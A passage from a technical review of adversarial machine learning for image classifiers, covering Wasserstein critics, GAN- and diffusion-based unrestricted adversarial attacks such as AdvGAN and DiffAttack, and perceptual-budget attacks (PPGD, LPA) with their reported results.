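Under some conditions, an optimal critic gives a meaningful score everywhere. In *Adversarial Regularizers in Inverse Problems*, Lunz, Öktem and Schönlieb (2018) studied how to recover an image from noisy or incomplete measurements, such as a CT scan. They trained a critic to distinguish real images from crude reconstructions and reversed the usual sign, so a high score means that an image looks unreal.

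Their theorem makes two assumptions. The real images must lie within a set $\mathcal{M}$ that is compact in a technical sense. If one replaces every crude reconstruction with the nearest point of $\mathcal{M}$, the results must also have exactly the same distribution as the real images. This does not require each reconstruction to return to its own original, only that the collection as a whole comes out right. The distance to the set,

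$$d_{\mathcal{M}}(x) = \min_{y \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - y\| ,$$

is then an optimal critic.

To prove this, let $P(x)$ be the nearest point of $\mathcal{M}$ to a reconstruction $x$. By the second assumption, the gap of any critic $h$ is the average of $h(x) - h(P(x))$. If $h$ has a slope of at most 1, this average cannot exceed the average of $\|x - P(x)\|$, which is the average distance to $\mathcal{M}$. The function $d_{\mathcal{M}}$ has a slope of at most 1 and is 0 on all real images, so it reaches that limit.

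The number-line example meets both assumptions, with $\mathcal{M}$ containing only the point 0. So by the theorem, $-|x|$ is an optimal critic with the usual sign convention, but the theorem does not rule out $-x$. Lunz and colleagues note that the optimal critic is not unique and can take different values away from the data. Training does not favour the one that measures distance to real images.

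The second assumption fails when a generator misses part of the real data, which is a common fault in GANs. Suppose half the real data are at 0, half are at 10, and the generator always outputs 3. Moving every output to its nearest real point would put them all at 0 and none at 10. The distance-based critic gives a gap of 3, but the true Wasserstein distance is 5, because half the outputs must move 3 units to 0 and the other half must move 7 units to 10.

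An optimal critic here is $f(x) = |x - 3|$. It gives 3 to the real data at 0 and 7 to the real data at 10, so it ranks real images by how far they are from the generator's output. It gives an even higher score, 17, to the point 20, which is far from any real data.

Critics nevertheless work well in image reconstruction. To recover $x$ from a measurement $y$, Lunz and colleagues minimise

$$\|Ax - y\|_2^2 + \lambda f(x),$$

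where $A$ describes how the measurement arises from the image. The first term keeps the image consistent with the measurement, and the critic $f$ discourages unrealistic results. On noisy photographs, this raised PSNR from 20.3 to 28.2 decibels. A hand-designed method reached 26.3, and a network trained on matching pairs of noisy and clean images reached 28.8. The result supports using a critic alongside a term that ties the image to something known. For an adversarial example, that could be a distance from the original.

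Following a critic's gradient for many steps is less reliable. Lunz and colleagues proved that a small first step along the gradient of a perfect critic moves the reconstructions toward the real distribution as fast as possible. After that step, the images no longer match the ones used to train the critic. *Convex Latent-Optimized Adversarial Regularizers for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2023) makes the related criticism that such a critic measures only how far the initial input is from the real images. An attack also takes many steps, and each may move the image farther from the critic's training data.

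*Convergent regularization in inverse problems and linear plug-and-play denoisers* also describes a convex version of the critic, which makes reconstruction more stable. Convexity would also make projection easier, but the score would measure realism less accurately. Under a convex penalty, the average of two images never scores worse than both of them, so a double exposure of two photographs must count as at least as realistic as the less realistic photograph.

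### How accurate trained critics are

This theory assumes an optimal critic, but trained critics are far from optimal. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, compared critics with exact calculations. They took two sets of 512 images from the same collection, trained small critics on them for 500 steps and measured the gap between the critics' scores on the two sets.

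| Images | Exact distance | $c$-transform | Gradient penalty | Weight clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.65 | 12.64 | 4.21 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.78 | 24.77 | 11.10 | 4.00 |
| CelebA (faces) | 43.07 | 43.06 | 28.17 | 20.93 |

The $c$-transform does not limit the network's slope. It uses the network only for the scores $f(x_j)$ of one set of images and calculates the score of each image $y$ in the other set as

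$$f^c(y) = \min_j \big\{\|x_j - y\| - f(x_j)\big\} .$$

The score $f^c(y)$ is the highest value that keeps $f(x_j) + f^c(y)$ at or below the distance between $x_j$ and $y$ for every $j$. Training then maximises the average of $f$ over the points $x_j$ plus the average of $f^c$ over the points $y$.

The figures for weight clipping are low partly because clipping estimates an unknown multiple of the distance. Five hundred steps is also a short training run. In a longer one, neither clipping nor the gradient penalty had fully converged after 15,000 steps.

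In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) largely removed both problems. They trained critics with the gradient penalty for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and divided the gap by the steepest slope they measured. The exact distance was 41.21, but the estimates were about a tenth of that. Changing the network, learning rate, batch size and penalty weight did not fix this. Even with points in two dimensions, the exact distance was 6.92 times the estimate at the end of training.

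When Mallasto and colleagues trained face generators, more accurate estimates of the Wasserstein distance did not lead to better images. The $c$-transform closely matched the exact distance between batches but produced blurry faces that looked like averages. The gradient penalty estimated the distance poorly but produced the best images.

The Wasserstein distance between two small samples is a poor guide to the distance between the distributions they come from. The expected error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the sample size and $d$ is the dimension of the data. By one estimate, $d$ is about 20 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so halving the error takes roughly a million times as many images. Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of samples from a single 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution, so the true distance was 0. They extrapolated that reducing the error to 0.1 would require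 more than $10^{20}$ samples.

Besides sample size, another problem is that the Wasserstein distance still compares individual images using the $L_2$ norm. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a batch of copies of the average face was closer in Wasserstein distance to random batches of real faces than another batch of real faces was. An average face has a low pixel error but looks unreal. When they used a version of the Wasserstein distance that needs far fewer samples, the generated faces were still blurry.

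They conclude that GANs with critics produce good images because they do not estimate the Wasserstein distance accurately. They attribute much of the benefit to limiting the critic's slope. In a small two-dimensional test, the same limit also improved an ordinary GAN with the log loss, although theory does not connect the limit to that loss. Their explanation for why less accurate critics do better fits the blurry faces but remains a hypothesis.

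A critic's gradient can still be useful when its gap is wrong. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, tested this on pairs of distributions with known optimal critics. They first chose a function with slope 1, then moved each image along a straight line on which that function falls by 1 per unit of distance. This guarantees that the function is an optimal critic and that the Wasserstein distance equals the average distance moved. They trained critics on the original and moved images and compared the results with the known answer.

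None of the methods Korotin and colleagues tested estimated the Wasserstein distance reliably, but some gave much better gradients. On 64 by 64 images of faces, gradients from the gradient penalty method had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the correct gradients, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Weight clipping and spectral normalisation gave positive but clearly lower values. Korotin and colleagues suspect that spectral normalisation restricts what the network can represent.

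They measured these directions on the moved images, which were part of the critics' training data. They also caution that their constructed pairs may not reflect how people use critics in practice. The results support using a critic's gradient to improve images like those it was trained on, but they are little evidence of how it behaves on an attacked photograph. A budget in units of the score would also mean something different for each critic.

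### The pixel norm inside the critic

A critic's slope is the change in score per unit of distance between images, and the usual gradient penalty measures that distance with $L_2$. Adler and Lunz (2018), in *Banach Wasserstein GAN*, showed how to use other norms. For a chosen norm $\|\cdot\|_B$, the penalty must measure the gradient with the dual norm,

$$\|g\|_{B^*} = \sup_{x \neq 0} \frac{\langle g, x\rangle}{\|x\|_B},$$

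which is the fastest rate at which the score can change per unit of that norm. The dual of $L_2$ is $L_2$ itself. For $L_\infty$ it is $L_1$, because changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the most effective direction changes the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Other norms add little to the running time if their dual norm is easy to compute.

Adler and Lunz also tried Sobolev norms, which can give more weight to edges or to large-scale structure. They compared generators on CIFAR-10 using the inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety. $L_{10}$, which emphasises the largest pixel differences, scored 8.31, and a Sobolev norm that emphasises large-scale structure scored 8.26, compared with 7.86 for an earlier $L_2$ version. The higher scores indicate better generators, but they don't measure whether any of the norms matches human judgements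 of which images look alike.

The shifted stripes differ from the original at every pixel by exactly twice as much as the blank grey square does. They are therefore twice as far from the original under every norm, so choosing a different norm cannot correct the problem.

Duality also holds for distances that do not come from a norm on pixels. One could feed a critic the feature vector $\phi(x)$ that defines the unweighted version of LPIPS and limit its slope with respect to those features. Its scores for two images could then differ by at most the learned perceptual distance between them. This critic would avoid the pixel norm's errors but would be subject to those of the feature network. For example, if the network gave two different images identical features, the critic would have to give them the same score.

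## Generating adversarial examples with a discriminator or critic in the loss

An attacker can add a discriminator's or critic's score to the loss that the attack minimises, or use a critic to train an image generator and then search the generator's output for images that fool the classifier. Both methods encourage realistic images, which is meant to address some of the shortcomings of a pixel norm.

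### AdvGAN, term by term

PGD computes a new perturbation for every image. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which instead trains a generator $G$ that takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ in one pass. AdvGAN needs the classifier only during training. Once trained, it altered 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately.

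The generator's training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{GAN}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{hinge}} .$$

- $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the classifier's loss on $x + G(x)$ for a wrong class that the attacker has chosen. It is low when the classifier favours that class.
- $L_{\mathrm{GAN}}$ is the ordinary GAN loss, with $x + G(x)$ as the generated image. It is lower when the discriminator takes the altered image for a real one. In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a squared-error version that trains more stably.
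- $L_{\mathrm{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)]$ penalises perturbations longer than $c$. If $c = 2$, a perturbation of length 1.5 costs nothing and one of length 2.5 costs 0.5.

AdvGAN keeps the pixel norm alongside its discriminator. Xiao and colleagues also imposed a hard $L_\infty$ bound on the altered images, 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. A limit like this is necessary because a discriminator is a no-reference measure, meaning it scores an image without comparing it to the original. It could therefore give a perfect score to a 3 in someone else's handwriting.

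The discriminator's contribution is less clear. On MNIST, with the same bound of 0.3, AdvGAN succeeded on 98.3% of images, and a version without the discriminator term succeeded on 91.1%. This is surprising because an extra requirement should make fooling the classifier harder. The bound permits the same perturbations in both cases, so a generator trained without the discriminator could have produced the same images. The improvement must therefore come from how training proceeded, and it is not evidence that the images looked more realistic.

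Xiao and colleagues tested realism on 100 photographs, altered within an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.01. Fifty people made 500 choices, each after seeing an original and its altered version for two seconds. They picked the altered version as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But 0.01 is less than three brightness levels, and perturbations that small might have looked realistic even without a discriminator. The study did not include images from a generator trained without one.

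AdvGAN also fooled a public, adversarially trained MNIST network somewhat more often than PGD did. The network was 88.9% accurate under AdvGAN and 93.7% under PGD. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that AdvGAN's advantage over other attacks may not hold in broader comparisons.

### Closeness in latent code

*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) uses the distance between latent codes instead of a pixel norm. Latent codes are the lists of random numbers that a generator turns into images. For MNIST, each code has 64 numbers, and nearby codes usually produce similar digits.

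They first trained a Wasserstein GAN and then a second network, the inverter $I$, which estimates the code of a given image. The inverter's training rewards it for codes that reproduce the image when the generator $G$ decodes them. The adversarial example for an image $x$ is then

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x),$$

which is the generated image with the closest code that changes the answer of the classifier $f$. The search for it is simple:

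1. Compute the code $I(x)$.
2. Draw 5,000 random codes within a small distance of it and generate an image from each.
3. If the classifier's answer changes for any of them, keep the one with the closest code.
4. Otherwise, widen the range by 0.01 and try again.

The search needs no gradients, so it also works on random forests, which have none. It does not use the critic's score. The critic helped to train the generator, and the attack relies on everything the generator produces being realistic.

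Zhao and colleagues report the distance between codes rather than a success rate, because the search widens until it succeeds. On MNIST, this distance averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% test accuracy and 1.61 for a small neural network with 98.7%. Across 80 classifiers, the more accurate ones generally required larger changes.

In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, people said that 88% of the images made against the random forest and 71% of those made against the neural network looked handwritten. They also found the changes more natural than those of a one-step pixel attack 78% of the time. But the participants were not asked which digit each image showed, so the results don't show whether the images kept their labels.

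In the experiments with photographs, the search made a classifier label pictures of churches as towers by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and, in one case, turning a tree into a tower. If the picture now contains a tower, the new label may be correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes to the latent code can produce images that seem to belong to another class.

A distance between codes also depends on the generator and the inverter. If the inverter estimates the code badly, the search starts from a different image. *AdvDiff* (2023), which proposes a later attack, notes that GANs are so sensitive to their codes that an adversarial code can produce entirely different content. A radius of 1.6 may therefore allow only a thicker pen stroke in one part of the latent space but a new digit in another.

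### Starting from nothing

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without an original image altogether. Their generator $g$ takes a latent code $z$ and a class label, so an attacker can request a 3. They trained it with a Wasserstein critic and a gradient penalty, alongside an auxiliary classifier $c$ that names the class of each image. To find a 3 that the target classifier $f$ labels as an 8, the attack adjusts the code to minimise

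$$-\log f(8 \mid g(z,3)) + \lambda_1 R(z) - \lambda_2 \log c(3 \mid g(z,3)) .$$

The first term favors images that fool the target, and the last favors images that the auxiliary classifier still labels as a 3. The middle term keeps the code near a random starting point, because without it the search might return the same image every time. $R(z)$ takes the distance of each number in the code from its starting value, counts only the part above a small allowance, and averages the results. The attack's loss again doesn't include the critic.

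The generated images have no original from which to take a true label, so Song and colleagues asked people to label them. Five workers labelled each image or marked it as not legitimate, and the majority vote decided the result. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote was right 99.6% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if the majority gave the image the label requested from the generator.

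Against two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, 86.6% and 88.8% of the generated images passed this check. The certificates guaranteed that perturbations of up to 0.1 could succeed on at most 35.0% of images for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. The guarantees remain valid because the generated digits are not small perturbations of existing images, but they offered no protection against this attack. Adversarially trained networks did no better, with the attack succeeding in 85.2% of attempts on MNIST, 84.2% on photographs of house numbers and 91.1% on faces classified by gender.

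Images meant to be a 1 scored below the averages, with only 48.3% and 57.3% passing the human check against the two certified classifiers. A 1 has so few strokes that many changes large enough to fool a classifier may also turn it into something else. The auxiliary classifier did not prevent this. *AT-GAN* (2019) similarly notes that the auxiliary classifier's agreement does not guarantee that an image looks realistic to people.

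People could usually tell the generated images from real ones, even though the images kept their labels. When people saw a generated digit next to a real one, they identified the generated one 76.8% of the time for the first certified classifier and 78.2% for the second. When Song and colleagues raised the PGD budget until PGD fooled the classifiers about as often as the generated digits did, people spotted the altered digits 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

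### WAGAN, a cautionary case

An attack can have "Wasserstein" in its name without using a Wasserstein critic. WAGAN, by Goel, Shah and Suresh, in *Learning Robust Neural Networks using Wasserstein Adversarial GAN*, is an example. The paper is an unreviewed preprint with experiments only on MNIST. It extends AdvGAN's loss with a fourth term:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{GAN}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{hinge}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, d_W(x, x + G(x)) - c)\big] .$$

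The discriminator uses the ordinary log loss. The distance $d_W$ is the image Wasserstein distance, which Goel and colleagues approximate with the Sinkhorn iteration. The loss has no term that keeps total brightness fixed, so attacks may again be able to exploit dimming.

Goel and colleagues tried three settings of $\beta$. With $\beta = -1$, the hinge term changes sign and rewards the generator for every unit of $L_2$ length beyond the threshold. The aim was to find images far from the original in pixel distance but close in Wasserstein distance. The table gives one ordinary classifier's accuracy on test images altered by each attack.

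| Attack | What limits the change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.30% |
| PGD | Maximum difference of 0.003 | 20.35% |
| AdvGAN | Penalty on $L_2$ length | 17.39% |
| WAGAN, $\beta = 1$ | Penalties on $L_2$ length and Wasserstein cost | 0.64% |
| WAGAN, $\beta = 0$ | Penalty on Wasserstein cost | 0.58% |
| WAGAN, $\beta = -1$ | Penalty on Wasserstein cost, reward for $L_2$ length | 0.44% |

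Goel and colleagues conclude that WAGAN is the stronger attack, but the budgets were not equal. PGD had a fixed limit, while the generators were only penalized for large perturbations and could still make them if that lowered the other loss terms enough. The paper also does not explain how it measures the 0.003. A per-pixel limit of 0.003 would be less than one brightness level and a hundredth of the usual MNIST budget. It would be surprising if PGD reduced accuracy to 20.35% under that limit, so the number may instead be something like an average squared difference.

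No people judged the images, which Goel and colleagues call "presumably perceptually similar" to the originals. An accuracy of 0.44% is easy to reach if the digits are no longer legible, and the variant that reached it was rewarded for large changes.

They also fine-tuned classifiers on each attack's images and tested them on all six sets of test images. The classifier trained on the $\beta = -1$ images had the highest average accuracy, 97.4%, compared with 91.2% for the one trained on PGD images. But they made the test images to fool the original classifier and generated none against the fine-tuned ones, so these figures are weak evidence of their robust accuracy.

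### What a combined loss rewards

In a weighted sum, a low loss on one term can offset a high loss on another. Suppose one altered image has a classifier loss of 0.1 and a realism loss of 0.8, and a second has losses of 1.0 and 0.2. If both terms have weight 1, the first image has the lower total, 0.9 against 1.2. If realism has weight 2, the second does, 1.4 against 1.7. The weights therefore determine whether the attack produces images that fool the classifier or images that look real.

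A penalty also doesn't define a threat model in the way a budget does. An attack with a budget lets researchers report how many images the model still classified correctly under every change the attack tried within a stated distance. With penalties, the distance differs from image to image, so a success rate means little unless it is reported with those distances or with human judgments of the images.

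The realism term trains the generator on the discriminator's gradient, so the generator learns to avoid flaws that the discriminator penalises but can still exploit those it misses. Alternating the training helps, because the discriminator then trains on the generator's latest flaws. But any flaws it still misses after the last round go uncorrected, and scoring the finished images with the same discriminator won't reveal them. A Wasserstein critic doesn't solve this, because its training leaves its score undetermined for most images.

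The failure that matters most for adversarial examples is a change of class. The surest way to make a good classifier output "8" is to draw an 8, which also passes any discriminator trained on all ten digits. This optimizes both loss terms but produces only a correctly classified 8. Xiao and colleagues guard against this by imposing a hard bound and training the discriminator on real images of the original class. Song and colleagues use the auxiliary classifier, which can itself make mistakes.

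Better target classifiers probably make the problem worse, since they leave fewer ways to change the classifier's prediction without changing what the image shows. Consistent with this, the images made against the more accurate classifier in Zhao and colleagues' pilot study looked handwritten less often, and people judged them to be farther from the originals.

### Diffusion models as the source of realism

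Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in this line of work. *VENOM* (2025) cites the poor image quality and low success rates of GAN-based attacks, especially on ImageNet. DDIM inversion runs a diffusion model's deterministic denoising steps backwards to turn a photograph into a noisy latent code. Denoising that code gives back almost the same photograph.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, built an attack called DiffAttack on this:

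1. Run the photograph backwards for a limited number of steps to get its code.
2. Denoise the code and pass the resulting image to a classifier.
3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss through all the denoising steps, and adjust the code to raise the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the final image.

Chen and colleagues' attack gets its realism from denoising, which tends to remove the grainy patterns that pixel attacks leave, rather than from a discriminator in the loss. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The first rewards fooling the classifier. The second spreads the diffusion model's cross-attention evenly over the image. Cross-attention maps record how strongly each part of the image relates to a word in the caption, here the name of the class, so evening them out disrupts the link between the object and its name. This should help the image fool other classifiers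 too. The third term keeps the self-attention maps, which reflect the layout of the picture, close to those of the original.

The number of backward steps matters as much as the weights. Taking many steps back lets the attack change the image more, but small changes to the resulting code can badly distort the image. After only a few steps, the code is so close to the finished image that little can change. Chen and colleagues therefore alter only the late denoising steps, which add fine detail without changing the overall layout.

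Two other diffusion attacks tie the image to its original differently. ACA maps the photograph onto a low-dimensional surface in the diffusion model's latent space and searches along that surface. To save time, it approximates the gradient through the denoising steps. AdvPP, from *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023), draws images from a distribution of the form

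$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{vic}}(x \mid y_{\mathrm{target}})\; p_{\mathrm{dis}}(x \mid x_{\mathrm{original}}) .$$

The first factor is large when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants. The second comes from a generative model trained or fine-tuned to produce variations on the original that keep its meaning. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so AdvPP also balances fooling the classifier against staying close to the original, but it measures closeness with a learned model instead of a norm.

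DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP are among the six attacks in *SCOOTER* whose images failed to pass as unmodified. DiffAttack fooled an ImageNet classifier trained to withstand $L_\infty$ changes of $4/255$ on 45.2% of images, ACA on 42.8% and AdvPP on 8.1%. Each attack sets the size of its own changes, so these rates do not compare the attacks at equal distance. *SCOOTER* describes ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

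More recent attacks differ mostly in what they do in the latent space. *SCA* (2024) adds guidance meant to preserve the image's meaning during the search. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats visual consistency and attack strength as conflicting goals and handles them in two stages, which makes training more stable than optimising both at once. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) saves computation by altering the compressed code that a diffusion model's autoencoder produces and decoding the result directly, without running the full diffusion process.

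*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports a diffusion attack that reduced the performance of three classifiers more than PGD did, with image fidelity at least as high. In one example, the classifier's answer changed from fluid around the lungs to emphysema, although the main anatomy looked the same. But even when the main anatomy is preserved, the correct diagnosis may change, because the signs of a disease can occupy a small part of an X-ray and a diffusion model can redraw them convincingly.

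## Searching for adversarial examples within a perceptual budget

In GAN and diffusion attacks, the size of the change depends on how the attacker weights the terms of the loss. Laidlaw and colleagues fix a limit in advance. Their neural perceptual threat model allows every image within a learned perceptual distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, and an attack looks for the allowed image that the classifier handles worst:

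$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(f(\tilde x), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,\tilde x) = \|\phi(\tilde x) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector of normalised activations that defines unweighted LPIPS. The loss $L$ is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class $y$, so the attack succeeds once $L$ rises above 0. If the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, $L$ is $-2$ and the attack has not yet succeeded.

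Jordan, Manoj and colleagues had already used LPIPS and SSIM to measure the distortion attacks cause in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019), and Laidlaw and colleagues credit them as the first to do so with LPIPS. One of their attacks on CIFAR-10 changed each pixel value by at most $8/255$ and reduced a defended network's accuracy to 36.1%. When the attack could also shift each pixel by up to 0.4 of a pixel's width, accuracy fell to 22.8%, and the perceptual distance from the original images was also smaller, by 7% under LPIPS and 13% under SSIM.

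Those attacks limited the noise and the movement, and Jordan and colleagues computed the perceptual distance afterwards. In another experiment, they searched directly for the misclassified image with the lowest LPIPS distance. The search succeeded on every image, and allowing movement as well as noise cut the average distance by about a third. They could have estimated accuracy at every budget by sorting the images by this distance, but they reported only the averages.

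### Perceptual PGD

Ordinary PGD finds the best small step, then projects the result back into the ball. Both operations are simple for a pixel norm but harder when a network computes the distance, so Perceptual PGD (PPGD), the first of two attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues, approximates them.

For a small change $\delta$, the features change by about $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is a table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. The loss changes by about $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is its gradient. The best step of perceptual length $\eta$ therefore solves

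$$\max_\delta\; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta .$$

At the solution, every pixel must offer the same gain in loss per unit of squared distance, since otherwise the attacker could shift some of the change to a pixel that offers more. This gives $J^\top J\,\delta = \lambda g$ for some number $\lambda$. Solving for $\delta$ and scaling it to use the whole length $\eta$ gives

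$$\delta^* = \eta\, \frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\|J (J^\top J)^{-1} g\|_2} .$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, the loss gradient is $g = (1,1)$, and the distance is twice as sensitive to the first pixel, so $J = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. Then $J^\top J = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, and $(J^\top J)^{-1}g = (0.25, 1)$. Multiplying by $J$ gives $(0.5, 1)$, which has length 1.118, so the step is $\eta\,(0.22, 0.89)$. Both pixels affect the loss equally, but the second changes four times as much because the distance is less sensitive to it. With the same budget, changing both pixels equally would give a step of $\eta\,(0.45, 0.45)$ and raise the loss by $0.89\eta$ instead of $1.12\eta$.

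If the sensitivity to the second pixel drops from 1 to 0.1, the step becomes about $\eta\,(0.02, 10)$. If it drops to zero, the formula is undefined, because the linear approximation puts no limit on changes to the second pixel. The attacker therefore gains most from directions to which the distance is insensitive, provided the classifier is sensitive to them. The result is a genuine adversarial example if people can't see the change either. But the budget can also admit visible changes, which don't belong in a threat model meant to contain only imperceptible ones.

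For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $J^\top J$ has over 22 billion entries, which is far too many to invert. Laidlaw and colleagues instead solve $J^\top J\,\delta = g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. It never needs the whole table, only its product with one vector $v$ at a time:

1. Move the image a tiny amount $h$ along $v$ and measure how the features change. This gives $Jv \approx (\phi(x+hv) - \phi(x))/h$, with $h = 0.001$.
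2. Send the result backwards through the network, as in an ordinary gradient computation, which multiplies it by $J^\top$.

They stop after five rounds, so the direction is only approximately the best one. A final rescaling gives the step the right perceptual length.

Projection is approximate too, because the set of allowed images need not be convex and finding its nearest point is hard. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximate methods. Bisection searches the straight line between the attacked image and the original for the point at distance $\varepsilon$ from the original, halving the interval ten times. Newton's method moves the image in the direction that reduces the distance fastest, using the slope to estimate how far to go, and usually gets inside the budget in two or three steps. In their appendix, they describe each method as the one used throughout the paper, but the main results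 match the runs with Newton's method much better.

The projection method can greatly affect the strength of a PPGD attack. With AlexNet computing the distance, one defended network's accuracy under PPGD was 45.2% with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method. Bisection produced the stronger attack when the attacked network computed its own distance, so a careful evaluation should try both.

### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

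The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty during the search:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(f(\tilde x), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(\tilde x) - \phi(x)\|_2 - \varepsilon\big) .$$

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows by $\lambda$ per unit of distance outside it. Suppose the loss still rises by 3 per unit just outside the budget. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss minus the penalty rises by 2 per unit, so the attack moves further out, but with $\lambda = 10$ it falls by 7 per unit, so the attack moves back toward the budget.

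The weight that keeps an image inside differs from case to case, so LPA adjusts it:

1. Start with $\lambda = 0.01$ and take a full series of gradient steps.
2. If the image is over budget, multiply $\lambda$ by ten.
3. Repeat for five rounds in total, so that $\lambda$ can reach 100.
4. If the final image is still over budget, project it back with one of the two methods above.

Each gradient step has a set length in perceptual distance, which starts at $\varepsilon$ and shrinks to $\varepsilon/10$. To find the corresponding pixel change, LPA makes a trial move along the gradient. If a trial pixel change of length 0.1 adds 0.02 to the distance, then a step of perceptual length 0.5 needs a pixel change of length 2.5. Like PPGD, LPA makes larger pixel changes where the distance is less sensitive, but it doesn't correct the direction of the gradient as PPGD does.

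Both attacks require a lot of computation. LPA takes about 600 forward and 400 backward passes through the networks when it runs the 40 steps per round that Laidlaw and colleagues used in testing and measures distance with a network separate from the classifier. Ordinary PGD with 40 steps takes 40 of each.

### Whose features measure the distance

The network that computes the distance can be the classifier under attack, which makes the attack *self-bounded*, or a separate network, which makes it *externally bounded*. A self-bounded attack needs only one network and takes less computation, but the size of the changes its budget allows depends on the classifier. If one classifier's features react twice as strongly to every change, the same $\varepsilon$ allows changes only about half as large, and that classifier looks more robust than it is.

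Self-bounded attacks are also at a disadvantage because fooling the classifier usually requires altering its later activations, which are part of the distance. When a separate network measures the distance, the attacker can look for changes that strongly affect the classifier but hardly affect that network. This makes the attack stronger, but some of its success may come from the second network's errors. *R-LPIPS* (2023) points out that distances built on deep features inherit neural networks' sensitivity to adversarial changes.

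Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two versions on an ImageNet-100 network trained on perceptual attacks. The network's accuracy was 39.6% or 53.8% under self-bounded LPA, depending on the projection, and 4.2% or 2.4% under LPA bounded by AlexNet. They set the self-bounded budget to 0.25 and the AlexNet budget to 0.5 because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. This conversion is rough, so unequal budgets may explain part of the gap. They used AlexNet for evaluation because it applies the same distance measure to every classifier and matched human judgments best among the networks they tried.

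### Attacks on networks trained against norms

The table shows how networks trained on pixel-norm attacks fared against perceptual attacks with an AlexNet budget of 0.5. The third column gives each network's accuracy under the kind of attack it was trained on.

| Images and training | No attack | Same norm attack | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
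| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 85.0% | 47.8% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-100, $L_\infty$ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100, $L_2$ | 75.3% | 41.0% | 22.0% | 0.5% |

Training on several kinds of attack together hardly helped. On CIFAR-10, the best network trained on a mixture of norm, spatial and recolouring attacks was 1.1% accurate under LPA. Even the best networks trained on perceptual attacks reached only 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

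When an attack defeats every network, its budget may be too large. In a crowd study at this budget, people called 27% of LPA's images different from the originals, compared with 9% of PPGD's. Visible changes therefore probably explain some of LPA's success, but they can't explain all of it. Since both attacks had the same limit, the gap also suggests that LPA, the stronger search, finds more changes that people notice but the distance underestimates.

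LPA worked on nearly all the ImageNet-100 images that were vulnerable to an $L_2$ or spatial attack, although the sets of images vulnerable to those two attacks overlapped only partly. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by measuring how far five kinds of adversarial images ($L_\infty$, $L_2$, JPEG, spatial and recolouring) are from the originals. The $L_p$ distances varied widely between kinds, while the LPIPS distances were similar. An $L_2$ ball large enough to include the spatial distortions would also include very heavy noise, whereas a moderate LPIPS ball can include all five kinds.

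The public benchmark *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) has since tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, including attacks with an LPIPS budget, at 20 strengths each. Every network did worse than random guessing against the attack that hurt it most. This result is the worst case across all nine types, so it doesn't show how much damage the LPIPS attacks did on their own.

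### Choosing the budget

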